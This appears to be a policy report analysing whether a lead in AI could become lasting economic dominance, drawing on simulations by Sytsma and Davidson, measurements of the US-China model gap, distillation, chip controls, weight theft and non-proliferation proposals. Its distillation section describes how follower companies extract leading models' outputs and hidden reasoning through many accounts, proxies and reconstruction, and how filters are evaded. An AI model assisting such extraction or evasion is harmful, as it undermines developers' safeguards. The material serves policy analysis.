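An example with invented values shows how small an increase in β and ρ can turn a closing gap into a growing one. Suppose the technology gap decays at 0.14 a year and the deployment gap at 0.10, which gives a product of 0.014. If β and ρ are each 0.10, their product is 0.010, and the gap closes with a half-life of about 38 years. If they are each 0.15, their product is 0.0225, and the gap grows at about 3% a year, doubling in about 22 years. Dominance would still be slow to arrive, since at that rate a leader with twice its rival's income would need about 60 years to reach a hundred times its rival's income.

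The remaining loop runs through hardware. When chips and electricity are scarce, the leader can't deploy all the AI it would like to, but a richer leader can buy more hardware, run more AI, learn more from it and become richer still. With quick investment, this loop widens the gap when β × μ exceeds λx × (λh + μ). Suppose the technology gap again decays at a rate λx of −0.14, and the hardware gap at a rate λh of −0.20. The gap then widens if β is above 0.42 when μ is 0.05, or above 0.14 when μ is 0.10. A shortage of chips can therefore protect the leader, provided that it reinvests enough of its income.

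Sytsma matches μ values between 0.003 and 0.1 with annual spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3% to 10% of GDP. The low end is close to the share of world output spent on cloud computing in 2025, while the high end would amount to a wartime mobilisation.

### Four thousand simulated contests

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He tried head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with fast and slow investment, and simulated each contest over 20 years. He based some ranges on history, using the spread of smartphones for the decay of the deployment gap, and the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres for the decay of the hardware gap. He had no evidence for β and ρ, so he let them vary from 0 to 1.

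| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The gap tends to close | 21% |
| The gap tends to widen, but income stays under 100 times the follower's by year 20 | 28% |
| The leader reaches 100 times the follower's income by year 20 | 51% |

A hundredfold gap is extreme, since reaching it from parity in 20 years would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. Leaders in the middle group were on average only about 30% richer than followers after 20 years, yet Sytsma counts these runs as decisive economic advantages too. That stretches his own definition, because a follower with three-quarters of the leader's income still has many ways to fight back.

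The gap tended to close in about a fifth of runs whether the head start lasted 3 months or 24, so a longer head start didn't make divergence more likely. But it did lead to larger gaps. With fast investment, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46% after a 3-month head start to 62% after a 24-month one. If the model is right, the strength of the feedbacks is a better guide to whether a lead will last than the length of the head start.

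Almost all the extreme results came from AI improving AI. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 got there by spending income on hardware, and two through deployment and learning alone. Contests driven at first by deployment usually run short of hardware as they grow, and reinvestment then matters more. Runs with an intelligence explosion were also faster, taking about ten years on average to reach that gap.

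The 51% reflects the range of λx that Sytsma chose to sample, so it should not be read as a probability. That range ran from −0.30 to 0.50, which meant that about 62% of the draws had an intelligence explosion built in. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with between 5% and 6% of the rest. If only one draw in ten had contained an explosion, the overall figure would have been about 13%. The difference between the two groups is more useful than the average because it shows that reaching a hundredfold gap depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research.

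The upper limit of 0.50 is shaky. It starts from an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that automated research could make software progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma takes a factor of four, then assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after the follower copies the leader. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be 0.21. The calculation also gives how fast a gap would widen, whereas λx is the rate at which an existing gap compounds. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

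### Acting early and acting late

Sytsma then asked what a follower could do. He reran the simulations that had ended in a hundredfold gap, changing the parameters from the moment the leader's income first passed five times the follower's. One set of changes, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, slows its research and limits its construction of new capacity. The other, ecosystem containment, keeps the leader's AI out of third countries through technical standards, procurement rules and limits on access to platforms.

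| Runs in which action at a fivefold gap prevented a hundredfold one | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial (weak, medium, strong) | 3%, 6%, 12% | 30%, 68%, 93% |
| Ecosystem containment (weak, medium, strong) | under 1% in each case | 10%, 15%, 19% |

Acting before the gap reached fivefold helped, especially against an explosion. In that case, early strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps, around twice as many as strong denial at fivefold. Where strong denial at fivefold failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by a little over a year with an explosion and by nearly seven years without one.

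Sytsma concludes that the timing of an intervention may matter more than its strength. That conclusion fits the explosive runs but not the others. In the other runs, strong denial worked about as well when it came slightly later, and it succeeded three times as often as the weak version, though these figures come from only about 80 cases.

The poor results against an explosion partly reflect how he set up the test. Strong denial takes 0.06 a year off λx, which can be as high as 0.50, so in most explosive runs AI keeps improving AI afterwards. A harsher measure might work better. It is also hard to see how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose any such measure unless it controlled something the leader couldn't replace, such as the machines that make advanced chips.

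### A world in which AI works and nobody is needed

The model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so production is never held back by jobs that only people can do. Each unit of AI does between 1 and 16 times the work of a person. Sytsma also tested a version in which AI is an imperfect substitute. A decisive economic advantage was still possible, but extra AI added less to output where human work remained important. In that version, a country whose AI writes all its software but whose hospitals still need nurses would pull ahead more slowly.

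He also assumes that alignment succeeds, that nobody misuses the AI systems and that they never escape control. In the model, a leader that deploys early therefore gets all of the learning without any accidents, so the results can't show that a leader is better off choosing speed over caution.

The model also simplifies catch-up by giving the follower the same catch-up rate whether the gap is 10% or tenfold, although a country that is falling badly behind would probably change its policies or look for allies. Sytsma acknowledges that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, some of the gaps that grow without limit in the model would instead level off at a large but finite size.

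Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), adds accidents to the analysis. Jackson expects frequent failures, from leaked data to broken infrastructure, and argues that countries should maximise AI's benefits minus the losses from these failures. A country that loses the race to advanced AI could then overtake the winner. Suppose the leader gains 10 units a year from AI and loses 4 to accidents, while a follower that starts two years later gains 9 and loses 1. The follower's total catches up eight years after the leader starts. Jackson uses hypothetical scenarios rather than measured losses, so he shows that this could happen but not how likely it is.

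### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Sytsma compares two blocs and leaves out trade in goods and services between them. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson compares one country with the rest of the world and includes trade between them. He presents his conclusions as tentative. The possibility interests him because a country that outgrew the others wouldn't need to attack anyone or break any international norm.

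Countries' economies today grow roughly exponentially. If two economies both double every 30 years, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. Davidson argues that high-level AI, together with robots, would change this by letting a country use its output to build more workers, whose output would pay for still more. The growth rate would then rise with the size of the economy. He illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the strength of the feedback.

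Suppose two isolated countries follow this equation. One starts with an output of 100, growing at 5% a year, and the other with an output of 50, growing at 2.5%. After ten years they produce 200 and 67, after fifteen years 400 and 80, and after nineteen years 2,000 and 95. In year twenty the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so it can only describe the period before some physical limit slows growth. Davidson thinks economies could be doubling in weeks before they reach such a limit, but he acknowledges that most economists expect no great acceleration.

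Trade makes it harder for one country to become dominant. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if all other countries traded freely, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he says a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. That figure only makes sense if American output rises eightfold relative to everyone else's, since eight times a quarter is more than the whole world economy. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

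No country makes everything it needs, however. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, including the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output and, with its output doubling every year or faster, would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. But the damage might not be equal, because a small country with an irreplaceable supplier could hurt the leader much more than its share of world output would suggest.

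Davidson worries most about diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to followers. Followers can copy the leader's products, steal its secrets, train their models on the outputs of its models, or buy the technology. In his example, American AI systems teach workers in German factories to build advanced robots. American companies would want to sell this service, and Germany has the workers and machines to use it. To stop this, the US government would have to forbid profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Davidson expects this only in special circumstances, such as after a small group seizes power in a coup, or if democracies jointly extend today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

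A reply under the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* is more confident. It argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human engineer will know the secrets, no human spy will be able to get near them, and a country further along will be harder to hack. It says even a small nation could then outgrow the world, given a head start of years or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. The argument is reasonable for research secrets, but it doesn't deal with the German factory, where the leader's companies sell the technology and nobody has to steal it. It also depends on how long the advantage in software lasts. If software progress slowed while robots and factories still took years to build, followers could get equally good AI in time to compete.

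Members of a winning bloc might also fear being cut off later themselves. If 51 of 100 equal partners can cut off the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop them if they shared an ideology, and a single government could prevent its own regions from breaking away.

A country could make a temporary lead permanent by seizing unclaimed resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the solar system's energy would have a far larger economy than any limited to Earth. Davidson isn't sure that a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of that energy. But a country that already had 90% of output could take 90% of the energy, and followers that later matched its technology would still lack its resources.

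Davidson thinks it unlikely, but not absurdly so, that even a single company would outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a company acquired $1 trillion of machines and factories that could build copies of themselves. It would need nine doublings to pass the roughly $400 trillion held by everyone else, and it might have only nine months before another company matched its AI. Davidson first estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after high-level AI arrived, which is far slower than the once a month this would require. He later judged faster doubling more plausible, because the AI would already have gone through a period of rapid software improvement. The company would also have to keep its own government from intervening during that time.

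### Adoption instead of invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks people pay far too much attention to who is first. In *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), he argues that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it in the contest between the United States and China. He told the *China Leadership Monitor* that this is because technologies have a major effect only when they reach users. A general-purpose technology such as electricity has potential users in nearly every industry, so a country gains most by spreading it across all of them.

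Ding's history covers Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan, and Japan's case is the closest warning for a leader in AI. Many people in the 1980s and 1990s expected Japan to overtake the United States because of its innovation in electronics and computing. Ding argues in his book, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, that the United States stayed ahead because it had far more software engineers and computer scientists throughout its economy who could put computers to use. He told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that countries should broaden their base of ordinary engineers and strengthen links between universities and industry instead of concentrating on elite research.

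He also expects the contest to be long, and told ChinaTalk that many revolutionary technologies took four or five decades to spread through society. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he describes competition in AI as a marathon of diffusion and criticises those who treat it as a sprint to AGI. If he is right, followers would catch up before an eight-month lead in the laboratory had much effect on national income.

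High-level AI could spread faster than electricity and computers did. Those technologies spread slowly partly because people had to learn new skills and reorganise their work. An AI that can do nearly all cognitive work could write the software, redesign the procedures and train the staff itself, which would make a shortage of engineers much less important. It couldn't instantly replace machines, rewire factories or change the law, so adoption would still take time, but probably not four or five decades.

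Current adoption gives some support to both sides. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites Microsoft figures for November 2025, when 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese used AI. That implies about 58 million American users and 150 million Chinese ones, so China has more users despite its lower rate of adoption. Microsoft also claims that AI is spreading faster than any earlier general-purpose technology, which is evidence against a wait of several decades. But the figures only count users, so they don't distinguish someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe from a company that has automated its accounts.

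Ding's view fits into Sytsma's equations, because deployment is one of the three gaps. The two differ on starting positions, since Sytsma never gives the follower a head start in deployment or hardware. The Japanese case therefore can't occur in his simulations. If the follower did have such a head start, the technological leader might end up poorer. With quick investment and plentiful hardware, a country whose technology is 22% better but whose use of AI adds 26% less to its effective workforce would have an income about 10% lower than its rival's.

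## How followers catch up, and how long a lead lasts

In Sytsma's equations, a single decay rate represents everything a follower does to catch up. A real follower can train its model on the leader's answers, read the leader's papers, hire its staff, wait for data to get cheaper, download models that other companies give away, rent or smuggle chips, or steal the finished system. The leader can block some of these routes but can do very little about others. Most of the evidence comes from Chinese AI companies, which have stayed within months of their American rivals despite having far fewer chips.

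### How far behind the followers are

A gap in months can be measured backward or forward. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 describes the backward-looking gap as the time since the leader was as good as the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower needs to become as good as the leader is now. The developer that finishes in March, eight months before its rival, has a forward-looking lead. Published figures are usually backward-looking because these can be calculated from test scores and release dates alone, while a forward-looking figure is a forecast. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published such a forecast in August 2026. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model equal to Claude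 Mythos by the end of the year.

ChinaTalk considers Epoch AI's work on the gap the most thorough. Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks into one index and compares the release dates of American and Chinese models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro itself. Other studies cover open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. NDTV reports one by AISI, the British institute behind the simulated-network tests. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes another by Mozilla, the non-profit that makes Firefox. Mozilla used data from METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports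 that Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared benchmarks whose questions are published with benchmarks whose questions are secret.

| Follower and measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Chinese models, average on Epoch's index | About 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| Chinese open-weight models, AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, Epoch | About 4 months |
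| Open-weight models, Mozilla's fit to METR data | 4.4 months |
| Chinese models, public benchmarks (Tveit Ihle) | 4 to 6 months |
| Chinese models, private benchmarks (Tveit Ihle) | 8 to 10 months |

The choice of test explains much of the spread. Tveit Ihle suspects that Chinese developers train their models to do well on the tests, possibly without meaning to, and CAISI found that DeepSeek's model did worse in private testing than the company's own report suggested. Results from private tests therefore deserve more weight. The measured gap also depends on timing, because companies release models every few weeks or months. A follower can look three months closer on the day it launches a model and three months further away a week later, when the leader launches one.

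A gap in points can mislead even more than a gap in months, because users' votes can be close even when the models differ greatly on hard tasks. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% (The Next Web, 2026). On Arena, where users vote on which of two answers they prefer, the two models scored 1,503 and 1,464. If the scores work like chess ratings, that 39-point gap means users prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, its smaller and cheaper version, roughly as often.

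Nobody has shown a clear trend in the gap. AISI's figures suggest that Chinese models are catching up, having been six to ten months behind for most of 2025. CAISI sees the gap widening, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis shows it holding steady. More recently, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch comparison that put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article also warned that new restrictions could widen the gap to nine months.

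The gap between companies in the same country is smaller than the gap between countries. In an Artificial Analysis ranking described by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models that scored between those two.

### Training on the leader's answers

Distillation is the catch-up method that worries American companies most. Helen Toner (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, defines it as prompting one model to generate outputs that can serve as training data for another. The follower sends the leader's model many questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to reproduce them.

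Copying takes less computing power because the follower can train on a better model's successful answers without running all the failed attempts. A frontier developer has no better model to copy, so it relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem repeatedly and the developer rewards successful attempts. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American firms now devote more than half of their computing resources to techniques of this kind, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In one study, training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

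The follower still needs a fairly large model to train. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics competition and the version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%, against 79.8% for R1. Epoch AI adds that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere, and that a follower probably still has to do some reinforcement learning. It guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably less than ten.

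Chinese companies have used distillation on a large scale, if Anthropic's accounts are right. Its first detailed report, which Toner summarises, described three firms using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. By September 2026 Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five firms in five months, and it attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. These are Anthropic's own counts, and they don't show how much the models improved. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that the first three campaigns had very mixed effects, and points out that much distillation is dull work such as cleaning up existing data. Kyle Chan argued in testimony to the House select committee on China that distillation can't fully explain the quality of Chinese models.

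Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to detect attempts to extract it. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic believes its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. The difference between a 90% and a 99% cut could determine whether distillers still get enough data. Epoch estimates that about 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) are enough to distil R1, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A 90% cut would leave 10 billion, more than enough for an R1, while a 99% cut would leave 1 billion.

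Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new measures. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' prompts and the answers they receive as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions.

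Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect a coding agent, a model that writes and tests software by itself. The agent often edits files and runs tests on the customer's own machine, where the customer can see each action. A follower can copy those actions and run the tests to see which code works. This makes the protection weakest for coding, the skill that matters most to automated AI research. Roughly 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report came from a MiniMax campaign aimed at coding by agents.

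A leader could stop distillation completely by keeping its best model to itself, but it would earn nothing from selling access to it. Hindustan Times reports that even Anthropic's milder measures might cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue.

Distillation alone is also unlikely to put a follower in front. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff in July that the company would not distil, because distilling would let it keep closing the gap but hardly ever overtake the leader. He admitted that the decision was making ByteDance fall behind. ByteDance can accept that because it has other income, while a start-up that depends on its model's reputation may have to distil.

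### Ideas, staff and falling prices

Followers also copy methods. Working from limited public information, a small academic team took seven months to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers built similar models within months, some with several times less computing power. Much of the help comes from knowing that something is possible, because a follower can then commit people and chips to a method without fearing a dead end.

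But copying takes time even when the idea is public. In Epoch AI's example, a follower understands a new model perfectly on the day of its release but still has to train its own, which might take three months, and the leader keeps making progress during that time. Leaders also copy followers. American developers read Chinese papers, and Chinese open-weight models are easy to study. If both sides gain equally from an idea, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power remains at the same relative disadvantage.

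Movement of staff between companies probably helps the leader at least as much as the follower. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for a smaller company takes along knowledge of what worked and what failed, which no paper contains, but rich companies can hire from poor ones more easily than the reverse. Epoch puts junior research salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions also stay there.

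Falling prices favour the follower more clearly, because the leader has already paid the higher price. Frontier developers buy new datasets and training environments (sets of tasks for a model to practise on), and suppliers often sell the same products more widely and far more cheaply months later. ChinaTalk gives a hypothetical example of two identical laboratories. The one that waits a few months pays a tenth of the price, gets the same training results and can spend the savings on something else. Exclusive contracts with suppliers could prevent this, but export controls and filters on questions would not.

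### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. Any company or government with suitable hardware can run the model, study it and train it further. Open-weight models trail the leading models by about four months, so companies and governments without a frontier laboratory can be close behind the leader. This makes it harder for the leader to keep a technology from everyone else.

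But most of those actors couldn't run the best open-weight models at full strength. Kimi K3, by the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's set-up for running it lists at least 64 specialised chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 below, so the gap for a small laboratory or a criminal group is well over four months.

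Mozilla's figures also show why a trend can be an unreliable guide to the future. Mozilla calculates that the length of task a model can do doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake the closed leaders in about eleven months. Few people expect this. Mozilla also advocates for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

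The lag could also change suddenly for reasons unrelated to research. Most strong open models come from Chinese companies, which could stop releasing them openly. Epoch has noticed Alibaba leaning towards closed releases, and Meta has also wavered on open ones. If the best followers closed their models, the open-weight gap would grow even though the followers were no further behind.

### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

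The United States and its allies dominate the production of advanced chips, and the American government restricts sales to China of the chips and the machines that make them. Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. But American developers have access to only about ten times as much as Chinese developers, because Chinese companies get hold of American chips.

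Some of this trade is legal. In January 2026 the United States approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip, although Beijing told its companies to hold off on buying it. Chinese firms have also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits, according to 80,000 Hours. Other firms use smugglers, who in one case replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of an invented brand.

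Renting chips abroad is the largest route around the export rules. The rules cover the sale of chips and, at least until recently, did not stop a Chinese company from using restricted chips in a foreign data centre. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 rented servers. They brought the training data in suitcases full of hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months, and planned to fly home with the trained model. The White House claims that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's latest chips through a cloud service in Thailand.

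Enforcement can work. When the US government threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. The US Department of Commerce has since tightened the rules on renting. Tom's Hardware cites reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity and that Zhipu has postponed releases for lack of chips.

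RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that controls can hurt a country badly without preventing it from building a strong model, because they affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A company short of chips can put most of them into one model and match a rival's older system, but it then has few left for experiments or for serving customers. A country whose best model is seven months behind can therefore be much further behind in how much AI it can use.

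### From chips to months

IFP has estimated how much of the gap comes from chips and how much of it distillation closes. In its more recent estimate, which ChinaTalk reports, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with computing power in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. From evidence such as the R1 experiments, it estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that lead. The remaining 6.5 months is very close to the gap Epoch measures.

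A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months to the lead. Two doublings equal 6.5 months, so 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Gaining time with chips alone is hard, because the leader would have to multiply its advantage by about 13 to add a year to its lead.

| Leader's advantage in computing power | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months |
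|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 50 times | 18 months | 12 months |
| 100 times | 22 months | 15 months |

The lower rows extend IFP's figures to a case where Chinese companies could use only chips made in China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) claims that closing both routes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which is close to the figures in these rows. Anthropic would profit from such a policy, since Chinese companies sell cheaper alternatives to its products, but its range isn't outlandish if IFP's conversion is right.

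The conversion from computing advantage to lead time is open to doubt. The earlier IFP report starts with a tenfold advantage and a lead of eight months, and cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven. The total of about 15 months is longer than the 13 months now derived from a larger advantage. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 in which the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has 14%, a ratio of only about five to one. At 3.25 months per doubling, that ratio would produce a lead of about eight months with no distillation. The Federal Reserve counted whole countries and IFP counted leading laboratories, so the two ratios aren't directly comparable. Still, the apparent effect of distillation depends heavily on the starting ratio.

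Other estimates offer less independent support than they appear to. Epoch's guess of a several-fold saving is consistent with IFP's factor of four, but both rely on the same R1 experiments. Hindustan Times quotes Saif Khan as saying that the gap could almost double without distillation, but Khan co-wrote the IFP report. The claim that distillation accounts for roughly half of the potential lead is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by cutting a follower off from distillation, though the recent restrictions may do so.

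### Stealing the finished system

The routes described so far give the follower a worse model than the leader's best, or the same model months later. Stealing the weights can give the follower the leader's best model as soon as the copying is done, including abilities the leader has never released. Fist and colleagues believe that well-resourced groups with state backing can already steal weights and that AI companies can't currently prevent it.

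A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model. With a sixteenth of the leader's computing power, it could run a model as good as the leader's, but only roughly a sixteenth as many copies. The leader's next model would reopen the gap in quality unless the thief stole that one too or used the first to build a successor. A model that could fully automate AI research would make building a successor possible, which is why Fist and colleagues expect foreign governments to prioritize stealing such a model.

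Theft is a serious problem for anyone racing for dominance. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction, the case for racing depends on the winner controlling AGI "while competitors do not". If a competitor steals a copy, that condition no longer holds, however long the winner's lead was. The more decisive a system looks, the harder rivals will try to steal it, so the leader can't infer from past security that its most important model is safe.

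Better protection is possible. RAND has drawn up guidelines for data centres at its two strictest security levels. It estimates that a secure centre for running models would cost $37 million to $50 million for a first prototype and $277 million to $345 million for a version that a large organisation could use. Both are small next to the tens of billions of dollars that a single frontier data centre will soon cost. But no commercial AI data centre comes close to the strictest level today, and the leader would also have to protect the weights during training. It may be too late to add this security after the leader has built its decisive system.

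### The same lag when progress speeds up

A seven-month lead may be too short for dominance while AI improves gradually. But the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in 2019 that gradual progress doesn't rule out a decisive advantage. If progress accelerates and the follower stays the same number of months behind, the gap in capability grows. If capability doubles every D months, a leader that is L months ahead has 2^(L/D) times the follower's capability.

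| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 11 times | 128 times |
| 13 months | 9.5 times | 91 times | 8,192 times |

Suppose we measure capability by the length of task a model can complete, as in METR's data, and the follower's model can complete tasks that take a human one hour. At today's pace of roughly one doubling every four months, a leader seven months ahead can complete tasks of about three and a half hours. If capability doubled every month, the same leader could complete tasks of 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. Longer tasks don't translate directly into weapons or income, so this doesn't make the leader 128 times as powerful. But the gap still raises the worry about level 30 facing level 15, even if no single step in AI is very large.

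The argument depends on the lag staying fixed, but IFP's explanation of the lag suggests that it might not. If the follower is behind because it has a sixteenth of the chips, it reaches the leader's present level after four doublings. Four doublings take 13 months now but would take four months if each took one. If distillation still saves the follower two doublings, the lag would fall from 6.5 months to two. The gap in capability would be a factor of four in both cases, so acceleration would not widen it.

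Which of these happens depends on what causes the delay and who benefits from the speed-up. Some delays don't shrink when research gets faster. If training still took three months and capability doubled monthly, a follower that knew all the leader's methods on the day of release would finish its own training when the leader was eight times as capable. Building data centres and negotiating for chips may be just as hard to speed up. But a follower can also use AI to copy faster. CNAS (2026), an American defence think tank, notes that MiniMax already claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

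The lag would grow if the speed-up came mainly from the leader's own AI systems and stayed inside the company. A leader with more chips can run more copies of a better AI researcher, and Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in chips stayed the same. Epoch suspects that the lag has held steady because the ratio of computing power has hardly changed, and it doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main chip designer, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese chip factories could catch up later. A leader that slowed down would let followers get closer, but it would also give them less to copy.

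Public release dates understate the gap, because American companies often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this and estimates the true gap at about nine months. The gap between internal models matters most for recursive self-improvement, because a company can use a model for research long before it sells access. The adjustment also makes IFP's accounts harder to reconcile, since 13 months minus 6.5 is 6.5 months, not nine.

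The dates can also make the gap look larger than it is. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models proprietary, and they may start keeping some of them secret. A government that had stolen an American model would have good reason never to release it, so the published gap could remain at seven months while the real one was close to zero.

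## What a dominant leader could dictate

If the leader has turned its lead into such superiority that no follower can stop it from enforcing its decisions, it could choose who may train powerful models, what safety tests those models must pass, who gets chips, who may use the best systems, and how much of the new wealth goes to everyone else. These choices depend on one another. A ban on training does little to restrain a country that can buy all the chips it wants, and a country that gives up its own AI will expect to use somebody else's.

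Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer its rivals a non-proliferation deal. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes a coalition of democracies that gradually wins over the rest of the world, and Anthropic's *2028* turns part of that idea into policy. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI is likely to kill everyone, describes a single act that would prevent anyone else from building an unsafe system.

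| Proposal | What others would give up | What they would get |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's offer | Building superintelligence outside the agreed rules | Peaceful uses of AI, and no interference in their affairs |
| Amodei's coalition | Competing with the democracies | A share of the benefits, and no fight against a stronger enemy |
| Anthropic's *2028* | For China, American chips and the chance to copy American models | For other countries, American AI to buy |
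| Yudkowsky's act | Any project that might build unaligned AGI | Survival, with nothing negotiated |

### A non-proliferation offer

Aschenbrenner would like the United States and its allies to be about two years ahead when they offer China a share of AI's benefits in return for accepting non-proliferation and safety rules. He thinks China would accept because it would know that it couldn't win. The rules would also apply to weaker states and terrorists, who could otherwise use a stolen model to develop biological weapons.

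He doesn't explain how anyone would check that countries were keeping to the rules. Yudkowsky's plan for a worldwide ban, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, suggests how much work this would take. Governments would track every GPU (the type of chip that trains most AI), limit the computing power of any training run, and be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the ban. They would also have to keep lowering the limit as training methods improved. If developers needed only a third as much computing power each year for the same result, the limit would have to fall to a ninth of its original level after two years and to 1/243 after five. As the limit fell, inspectors who began with a few giant data centres might end up having to monitor ordinary companies' server rooms too.

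A rival should accept the deal only if it is worth more than continuing to compete. Suppose China's government believes it has a 20% chance of catching up, values success at 100 units, and expects further competition to do it 5 units of harm. Competing is then worth 15 units, so any offer worth more than that is attractive. If its chance of catching up rises to 50%, the offer must be worth more than 45. A leader whose lead is shrinking therefore has to offer more for the same promise.

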